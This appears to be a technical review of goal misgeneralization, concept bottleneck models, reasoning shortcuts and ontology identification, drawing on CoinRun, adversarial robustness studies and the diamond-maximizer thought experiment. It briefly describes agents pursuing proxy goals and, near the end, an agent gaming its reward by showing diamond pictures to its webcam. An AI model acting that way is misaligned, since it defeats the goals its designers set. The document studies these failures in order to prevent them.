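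With the coin and the wall, the four goals that fit are to touch the coin, to touch the wall, to touch both, or to touch either. In general, m features that always agree leave 2^(2^m − 2) goals that fit. For ten features, this number has 308 digits, so a restriction that still allows ten such features leaves the goal almost as undetermined as it was without the restriction.

A restriction can also exclude the right goal. Suppose the designers endorse only the wall, because they think of the task as finishing the level, but the players want the coin. "Touch the wall" is then the only one of four goals that fits. The goal is identifiable but wrong, and the designers cannot tell this from the training data because the wall and the coin always coincide. An unrestricted learner would at least have had the right goal among its 64. If some training levels had the coin away from the wall, no goal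 based on the wall alone would fit, and the designers could tell from the remaining errors that they had left something out.

A learner with a large version space may still choose well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where two goals call for the same behaviour in all training conditions but very different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that if a training method could produce any agent that does well in training, it may produce one with the wrong goal in these cases. (The paper's impossibility theorem about honest reporting applies the same idea.) This condition matters because real training methods favour some goals over others. A restriction rules out some goals completely, while other methods make some goals more likely.

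### What behaviour and unlabelled data leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone can't determine what its goal is. They consider an observer who watches a person to work out what the person wants. Because people make mistakes, the observer has to infer both a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation knows only the policy π = p(R).

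Any reward at all fits this policy. For whatever R the observer proposes, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Scientists usually exclude contrived explanations like this by preferring simple ones, but here some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants, at each moment, exactly the action they take.
- The person wants to avoid every action they take, and always chooses the worst option.

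Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases takes longer to describe than any of these. A sensible account also has an opposite that is about equally simple and predicts the same behaviour. Someone who eats chocolate every day may love it and plan well, or hate it and plan as badly as possible. To choose between these accounts, the observer needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

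Restricting an agent to endorsed features does not solve this problem, because a goal and its opposite use the same features. For example, "patients keep their sight" and "patients lose their sight" are both about sight. The problem is most serious for a machine that learns human values by watching people, since it has to do better than they do rather than copy their mistakes. People trying to work out a machine's goal are in a better position, because they know that training selected the machine for scoring well, and they need to know its goal mainly to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't seen.

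Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a machine cannot find the meaningful features in unlabelled data by itself without further assumptions about both the learner and the data. Any plan to have a machine find features this way, and people then choose which ones to endorse, therefore depends on such assumptions.

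Suppose pictures of a shape vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define two new quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each pair can be worked out from the other, so a model built on u and v generates exactly the same collection of pictures as one built on size and brightness. No one can tell from the pictures alone which pair is meaningful. Locatello and colleagues show that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors can be remixed like this in infinitely many ways, with every new factor depending on all the old ones.

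They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting values and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. The theorem doesn't make the task hopeless, because real data may have structure that a suitable learner could exploit. But somebody has to supply the assumption that picks out size and brightness as the right pair, and a list of endorsed features is one way to do that.

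### Which goal a learner chooses

Of the 64 fitting goals in the coin example, 55 depend on all three features, six depend on two, and only three depend on one. A learner choosing at random would usually pick a strange rule, such as "touch the coin or the wall, but not when you are at the far right unless you are touching both".

Neural networks are more likely to learn some functions than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible networks than complex ones do, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer. In the coin example, this simplicity bias would favour the three single-feature goals, leaving three serious candidates instead of 64.

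A bias towards simplicity would not necessarily favour the right goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever substitute goal is easiest for the network to compute, or brings success most often. For example, an agent trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level can succeed by moving right, without recognising the coin. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts that the bias can be so strong that a network relies only on the simplest feature available.

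Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to correct its errors. As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct, while the intended rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total until there are 450 examples, after which the intended rule takes fewer. More data therefore helps when the shortcut sometimes fails. In the original CoinRun levels it never failed, so on this account more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Marty and colleagues also find that limiting the data can help, by stopping a learner from picking up complex but unreliable cues.

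Designers can adjust the simplicity bias to some extent. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and Jiang (2025) trained networks to learn their own activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their inputs. On image tasks, the learned formulas were nearly identical to the standard ones, but in some cases of shortcut learning, formulas that biased the network towards more complex functions worked better.

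It is hard to predict which feature a learner will find easiest. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching the colour rather than the shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used the same algorithm to train agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

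Their 108 agents were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. An agent's first goal also affected what it learned from its second. If the first was a red cross and the second a black cross, the agent learned to value the cross more and the colour black less than it otherwise would have. Most commercial language models also go through several stages of training, so counting only the goals that fit the last stage may miss preferences left over from an earlier one.

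### Whether the restriction is necessary

Varied training data can also shrink the version space. In the coin example, each new combination the learner sees halves the number of goals that fit the data. Moving the coin away from the end of the level reveals two new combinations, the coin alone and the end without the coin, which reduces the 64 goals to 16. Only one of those 16, "touch the coin", depends on a single feature. A learner that prefers simple rules would probably choose it, even though the data still allow 15 others.

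The experiments are consistent with this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

But a few varied examples aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner fails only in the unusual mazes. If these make up a share α of training, it loses at most α of the reward it could have earned. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in place whenever α is no larger than ε.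 In two of their three tasks, about 10 per cent of the training levels had to be unusual for the agents to learn the right goal, and in the third about 1 per cent.

The version space contains only goals that fit every example, so it leaves out goals that fit nearly all of them, which real training can also produce.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing the levels by regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so it soon meets many of them. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

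The strongest version was highly robust even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was unusual, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When the program estimated that reward instead, it did worse than ordinary training on one task. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and if no such levels exist at the start, it needs a way to create them.

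Unlabelled examples can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, even though it got no reward information there. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate things, but not which one people care about, so the training method needs another way to choose between them.

For concepts, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that sufficiently varied classes can replace a list. If a learner knows which pictures show sharks and which show turtles, it can separate what is specific to sharks, such as a sleek body, from what the two share, such as the ocean. If the classes differ enough, it can recover every concept that depends on the class, though not the concept's name or the scale people measure it on. The proof assumes,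 among other things, that a picture fully determines its concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that, in theory, even a couple of examples in which two concepts vary separately are enough.

People would still have to match the recovered concepts to their own. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that they can do this if a model has swapped two digits, but not if it has merged them.

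People can deliberately vary only the features they know about, such as the position of a visible coin. Adversarial training partly solves this problem for faint patterns by varying them, which restricts the learner. The case for a restriction is therefore strongest when an unwanted feature always accompanies a wanted one and nobody can produce examples that separate them.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned in 2022 whether every unwanted influence must be removed. He thinks of a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who values sweets may reach for one when they see it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate at the word. If a few of these habits disappeared or responded to slightly different things, the person would still value sweets. By the same reasoning, an agent could still be aligned even if a specially designed input would wrongly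 trigger some of its influences.

Turner contrasts this with an agent that looks for the plan a judge will rate highest. This agent gains from any mistake the judge makes, so the judge has to be right about every plan the agent can think of. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls this kind of robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. An agent that wants diamonds, rather than high ratings for producing diamonds, has a reason to avoid plans that fool its own sense of what a diamond is, because being fooled gets it fewer diamonds.

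If Turner is right, a few non-robust features are tolerable as long as the main influences are the right ones. But when the training data fit many goals, the main influences may be wrong, as they were for the CoinRun agent. Being careful about its own thinking would not have made that agent pursue the coin. And although caution can keep an agent from seeking out misleading inputs, it doesn't stop people from supplying them.

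*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the opposing worry that a learned test of whether an action is good may be right about almost every ordinary action and still be unsafe for guiding a huge search through extraordinary ones. The essay recounts a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected learned classification boundaries to keep such faults with any realistic amount of computing power. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably remove them, given a large enough model and enough data. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view, because attacks on robust image classifiers often change what people see in the image too, though the altered images still contain some marks that mean nothing to a person.

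### Whether the restriction is sufficient

People can see and name the coin, the wall and the far right. A rule that allowed any human concept would have left all 64 goals in place, so the most famous case of goal misgeneralization does not depend on alien features. The same is true of the yellow gem and the red line. A restriction would have worked in CoinRun only if somebody had already decided that the coin alone mattered and had given the learner a reliable way to detect it, which is almost the same as stating the goal.

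Many decisions should depend on several features, and these can coincide in training too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* with a concept bottleneck model that takes two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The training pairs covered every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one.

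The endorsed features are "first digit odd" and "second digit odd". Three of their four combinations appear in training, so two of the 16 possible rules fit the training data. The correct rule is that exactly one digit is odd. The other rule, that the first digit is odd and the second is even, fails on every unseen pair. The researchers varied how much help the model got and measured its answers with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

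| Help beyond the odd/even labels | Score on familiar pairs | Score on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Direct training of the rule on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True value of every digit | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Teaching the model every digit therefore helped, but it did not reliably produce the right rule. Even with both kinds of help, the rule scored only 0.69 when the researchers tested it separately on the true digits of unseen pairs, and its score varied widely between runs.

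Without concept labels, a model can go wrong in many more ways. When the rule is fixed, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ways to misread the digits 0 to 4 and still get the right answers. If the model also has to learn the rule, there are about 100,000 wrong combinations of reading and rule.

They also prove that, under some conditions, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, apart from their names and order. This holds if the image determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, the model gains nothing by hedging between concepts, and the count of wrong combinations is zero. The count is zero when the model has to predict the sum itself instead of whether it is odd, and most of the models they tested on that task recovered the digits. A more informative label can therefore remove an ambiguity that a list of concepts leaves in place.

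A builder can make this count roughly before training. For a short list of yes/no concepts, the builder checks which combinations occur in the data. Each missing combination that could occur in use doubles the number of rules that fit the data. Ten concepts give 1,024 combinations, and most datasets will lack many of them, so the builder also has to consider which missing ones would matter and which rules the learner is likely to prefer.

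In language models, even a goal made entirely of endorsed ideas may not generalise as people expect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on one value at a time and measured how far each model's behaviour shifted on the others. The 66 values came from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values predicted almost nothing about how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45. So people could read and approve every value on such a list without knowing how training a model on one would change its behaviour on the others.

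## Checking that a restricted learner uses the concepts as people mean them

In the simplified coin game, restricting the learner to the coin feature left only one goal that fitted the training data. This result assumes that the learner's "coin" feature responds only to coins. If the feature also responds to the wall, the agent may still run to the end of the level, and neither its training score nor its list of permitted features will show why.

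A builder has to test whether the learner uses each concept as people mean it. An adversarially trained network can ignore changes that people can't see and still classify images differently than people do. In a concept bottleneck model, the value for a named concept can carry unrelated information or stand for the wrong thing.

### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and made pictures on which two of them strongly disagreed.

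For each picture, they gave two networks different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An image generator produced candidates, and a search program repeatedly adjusted the generator's input to raise the probability that each network assigned to its own target. The results looked like objects rather than noise because the search didn't change pixels directly. They made three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

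Sixty people each saw 168 of the pictures, chose between the two target classes, and marked every choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture. On pictures built to make two networks disagree, the four networks predicted an individual's choice 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted it 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks were right only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time.

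This test is deliberately hard. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50 per cent. The informative result is that no network came out ahead. The test could have detected a better network, because when the team simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. The search also targets each network's weak spots, so the low scores don't show how often its answers would differ from people's on ordinary photographs.

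Networks that played no part in making a picture give a fairer comparison. Each of the same four networks scored between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent on pictures built against the others. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these 17, the more robust networks did not agree measurably more with people.

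Reznik and colleagues think the gap exists because adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same for pictures close to each training photograph. It doesn't directly train the network's answers for pictures further away, though people still have firm opinions about those.

Their study covers one kind of robustness and one size of change. They used one trained copy of each network, and other teams had trained the networks in different ways, so they can't say what makes one network more human-like than another. They also couldn't run the search against an individual person, who might also have weak spots that other people don't share. The results don't show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people, because they tested no ordinary networks. In earlier research on small images, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with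 an ordinary one.

Across vision models in general, robustness and human likeness are only loosely related. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to recordings from primate visual cortex explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1 per cent under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy under stronger ones. The main exceptions were benchmarks of how models respond to texture and shape, several of which predicted robustness well. The attacks were small, at most 1/255 per pixel, but the result, like that of Reznik and colleagues, suggests that a robustness score is a poor substitute for asking people.

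### When a concept's value carries something else

Suppose a list of concepts for birds includes wing colour but not beak length, and two species have yellow wings but different beak lengths. A bottleneck model could give "yellow wings" a value of 0.95 for the long-beaked species and 0.85 for the short-beaked one. Both values count as a yes, so the model gets the concept right every time, but its last step can still distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.9. Information about beak length has then leaked into the value for "yellow wings".

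An intervention can expose this. A person looks at a short-beaked bird, confirms that its wings are yellow, and sets the yellow-wings value to 1. That erases the information about the beak, so the model classifies the bird as long-beaked. A true correction has made the answer wrong, which should rarely happen if the value represents only whether the wings are yellow.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to how people train these models. Training pushes each value to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information, so in principle one value could encode the entire image. In the paper's tests of standard bottleneck models, error sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected. Some of that rise may come from how the corrections are made. The true value is only "yes" or "no", so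 researchers usually replace the model's value with one near the top or bottom of the range it has produced, which is a rough guess at what the model would have used.

They therefore also measured leakage directly. They left some known attributes N off the concept list, then trained one classifier to predict them from the true concepts C and another to predict them from C together with the model's concept values Z. The improvement estimates

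I(N; Z|C) / H(N),

the share of the uncertainty about N that the values remove beyond what the true concepts already reveal. If the values contained only their concepts, it would be zero.

Their repair penalizes any part of a concept's value that can't be predicted from the true concept. A setting controls how strict the penalty is. The table compares standard models with the strictest version.

| Task | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strictest | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strictest |
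|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape, MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Object shape, Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the two shape tasks, the listed concepts contain little information about the answer, so most of the standard models' accuracy came from leakage. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed almost none of the measured leakage.

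The measure can also miss the most important leak, which is of the answer itself. With the mildest penalty on Shapes3D, leakage of the hidden attributes fell to 2.5 per cent, yet accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The model's concept values had lost most of their information about the floor and wall colours but still encoded the shape, which was the answer. A builder should therefore also check whether the bottleneck model clearly beats a classifier trained on the true concept values.

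A simpler repair passes only a yes or a no to the last step. In the bird example, both species would then get a yes, and the beak information would be lost. The repair lowers accuracy when the list is incomplete, and one model of this kind scored 24.2 per cent on the MPI3D task. The repair also discards genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

Leakage tends to grow with the number of concepts, because the last step has more values to combine. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, describe how a model may use vehicle concepts such as "body paint" and "doors" to recognise cats. They replace the single long list with a tree of small ones, so that the model judges a picture mainly by the concepts along that picture's branch. The tree matched the accuracy of a flat list with the same number of concepts. However, the method needs a sensible tree, and in specialised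 fields a person may need to review one built automatically.

### Testing the concepts with the correct rule

Many builders now add a bottleneck to a network that is already trained. They teach it the concepts using either a separate collection of labelled pictures or labels from a vision-language model, which matches images to text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether concepts learned this way match their names.

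Accuracy can't show whether a learner uses the concepts as people mean them, because models can score well even with meaningless concepts, as Tapli and colleagues also found. If the concepts are random combinations of a network's activity, and there are enough of them, the last step can reconstruct the original activity and classify from that.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the learned last step with the correct rule. They used artificial pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, colour and texture fully determine which of 36 classes they belong to. If the concept values are sound, this rule should give the correct class.

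| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy, learned last step | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

The learned last step hid every failure. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out over many examples. But the vision-language models made systematic errors, such as repeatedly missing the same concept, and the bottleneck learned those errors as part of the concept.

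The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85 per cent of individual concept values right, but applying the correct rule to those values gave answers barely better than guessing. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given picture, and a model can score well by answering "no" too often. A builder should therefore count missed concepts and false alarms separately.

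When the concept labels come from a different collection of pictures, poor transfer can be detected without concept labels for the new task. The team trained a classifier to tell from the network's activity which collection a picture came from. The better the classifier did, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. The most reliable fix is to label concepts on pictures from the place where the system will work, an expense these methods were meant to avoid.

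The correct-rule test works only for tasks where people know the rule and the listed concepts are sufficient, and a real diagnosis may meet neither condition.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A model can even pass the correct-rule test with the wrong concepts if it learned them through that rule. In neuro-symbolic systems, people write the rule and a network learns the concepts, usually from the final answers alone. The network can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

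*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that swaps the two concepts still stops at exactly the right times. More driving data won't reveal the mistake, even if it covers every combination, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. But the car's explanations will be wrong, since it will report a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during emergencies, because the network classifies them as red lights.

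Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that such misreadings are perfect solutions to the problem the network was given, not failures of training. Whether they exist depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective, and which readings the network can learn.

For example, suppose a picture contains two binary digits, and the answer is whether they differ. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four possible pairs to readings. A mapping always gives the right answer if matching pairs are read as matching pairs, and differing pairs as differing pairs. That leaves two choices for each pair, or 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately with the same function, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

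Data can remove shortcuts when the rule treats the concepts differently. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

A shortcut is easy to overlook when checking by hand. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* proposes another fix for the same two examples, making the network predict each pair's product as well as its sum, and states that only the correct reading then fits. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the right sum, 9, and the right product, 20.

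A tool called countrss can estimate the number of shortcuts from the rule and the combinations in the data before anyone trains a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a way to check whether any shortcuts exist, but also proves that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. No known method finds the smallest repair quickly in every large case either.

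After training, the surest test is to compare the learner's concept values with human labels. Without labels, a builder can train several copies from different starting points and check whether they assign the same concept values. If all the copies give the right answers but their concept values differ, at least some have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

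The proposed repairs differ mainly in how much labelling they need.

| Repair | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Label the concepts in the training data | Expensive, and in the worst case people must label every combination of concepts |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Cheap, but works only if the network represents examples of the same concept similarly |
| Add a true rule that separates the concepts | Needs expertise, and some tasks, such as addition, have no rule to add |
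| Train on several tasks that share concepts | Needs labels for every task, and some combinations leave shortcuts |
| Make the network read each part of the input separately | Works only if the input divides into parts, and may leave some shortcuts |
| Make the network rebuild the image from its concepts | Needs no extra labels and discourages merging two concepts, but has mostly been tried on sums of digits |

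A method that works in simple tests may fail in realistic ones. Labelling concepts prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not on a benchmark of real driving scenes. None of the four repairs that researchers had tried on that benchmark prevented them all.

### When a missing concept distorts the others

A concept missing from the list can also make the listed concepts go wrong. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. If the traveller goes underground, both poles get closer, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

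They call a hidden concept frustrating if its relationships with two known concepts contradict the relationship between those two. Each of the three pairs gets a plus if the concepts tend to rise together and a minus if one tends to fall as the other rises. The three concepts are frustrated if the product of the signs is minus. Here, each distance tends to fall as the other rises, and depth tends to fall as either distance rises, so all three signs are minus and their product is minus.

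The team looks for frustration in a real network by comparing the directions that represent the listed concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds without human labels. They give more weight to differences that affect the answer in borderline cases. On artificial data, this weighted comparison reliably detected frustration, while ordinary similarity between directions didn't. Frustration also made bottleneck models less accurate and their concept values less faithful, but an unrestricted network did about equally well whether or not the hidden concept fitted in with the known ones.

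They then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with its intensity left out. The other was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern left out. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two.

The evidence from real data is thin. The p-value was 0.0488 in each task, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs whose data overlapped. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance, so they didn't show that the method can find one that nobody has thought of. Their formula for how frustration affects accuracy assumes simple linear relationships. For now, a high score is a reason to look for a missing concept. To make the repair, someone then has to name the concept and label examples of it.

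### Checks in order

A builder can start with the check that needs no trained model, then use human labels, and leave the experiments with volunteers until last.

1. Count the misreadings of the concepts that would still give the right answers, and change the rule or the data if there are any.
2. Have people label the concepts on new examples from the place where the system will work. Compare these labels with the model's values, counting misses and false alarms separately.
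3. Replace the learned last step with the correct rule, or with one trained on the true concept values. A large fall in accuracy means that the learned step was relying on something else.
4. Correct the concept values, first one at a time and then together. If error rises, look for leakage.
5. Try to predict attributes that aren't on the list from the concept values, after allowing for what the true concepts reveal.
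6. Train several copies and compare their concept values. Where the copies disagree, look for a shortcut or a missing concept.
7. If the restriction relies on adversarial training, generate pictures that divide the model from other robust models, and ask people what they see.

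## Stating the goal in human concepts while the world model stays free

A builder can let a predictor use any concepts it learns and state only the goal in human terms. A system that manages diabetes treatment would then forecast from any pattern it finds in a retinal photograph, including patterns humans have no name for, but it would choose treatments to preserve patients' sight.

The predictor loses no accuracy this way, because it can still use everything a concept list would leave out. Leakage stops mattering too, since nobody is trying to keep information away from it. But the builder now needs a translation. Let s be a state of the world as the machine represents it, and let U be a score that people give to states described in their own concepts. The system should choose the action a with the highest value of

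E[ U(φ(s)) | a ],

where φ turns the machine's description into the human one. People can write U, and training can supply the forecasts. Finding φ, and keeping it correct as the machine learns, is the problem of ontology identification.

### Goals that a better model leaves behind

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, writes that the problem was first known as an ontological crisis and credits de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) with defining it. Programmers write an agent's goal in terms of an ontology they understand and have given the agent. The agent later replaces that ontology with a more accurate one, in which the goal may no longer mean anything.

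Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. People face a similar problem. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, then stops believing. If she still wants to help them, she has to find a new reason to do so.

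One way to keep the goal stable is to define it by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, so the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposes computing φ from the structure of the two models. Each model has a finite number of states and specifies how every action changes the state and what the agent senses in each state. A search program looks for a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back, that let each model stand in for the other. To test a pair of maps, it translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there, translates the result back and compares it with what the new model predicts. It does the same in the other direction, also compares the predicted sensor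 readings, and adjusts the maps to reduce the total disagreement.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four cells and has the goal of being in the rightmost one. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It matched the new middle cell about equally with old cells 2 and 3. The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the new rightmost cell and 0 to every other cell, as a person would expect.

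This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it reaches an end. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the same map would give new cell 2 a score of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is the right score for the middle cell depends on why anybody wanted the agent in cell 2, and neither model contains that information. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large ontologies.

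Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems that vary widely in difficulty. Heat is among the easy cases, because a law connects it to the motion of molecules. Pain is harder, since different physical states can produce it in a person and a chimpanzee, or in the same person at different times. Other cases depend on context, such as pointing a finger, which is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu also reports that the researcher Stuart Armstrong sees fairly little danger in an agent whose scrambled goal refers to nothing it can influence. Armstrong considers it far worse if the goal becomes very noisy, because people would struggle to notice.

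### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how to build an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Pärnpuu believes Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the page, though others could edit it on Arbital, a website for discussing such problems. To make the goal as clear as possible, the page defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent may use unlimited computing power, so the only remaining difficulty is specifying what it should pursue.

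Even so, there are two obstacles. First, people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath quarks. Second, even programmers who knew the true physics might be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's world model.

AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensory inputs and rewards. It gives more weight to simple programs and to those that have predicted well. One of these programs may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but the programmers can interpret only that program's output, such as the bits it predicts from a webcam. If they rewarded the agent for seeing diamonds, it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

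People face a milder version of this problem with animals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) points out that a dog can't tell anyone how it sees the world, so its owner has to guess from its behaviour and may never know whether the dog has a concept of a human being. Researchers might be able to look directly at a machine's internal representations, but this could turn out to be too hard or conceptually confused, and an uncooperative system might defeat it.

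### An agent that believes only in atoms

The programmers could overcome the second obstacle by restricting the agent to models they understand. Arbital's worked example of such an agent is AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know the physics of about 1900.

1. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms. All the simulations use the same format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it.
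2. The goal is to have as many type-6 objects as possible that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent can compute this number for any future it imagines.
3. A fixed rule turns the simulated light that reaches the agent's webcam into predicted camera data.
4. The agent gives each simulated universe a probability and updates it as observations come in.
5. It works out how much diamond to expect after each possible action, averaged over the universes by probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

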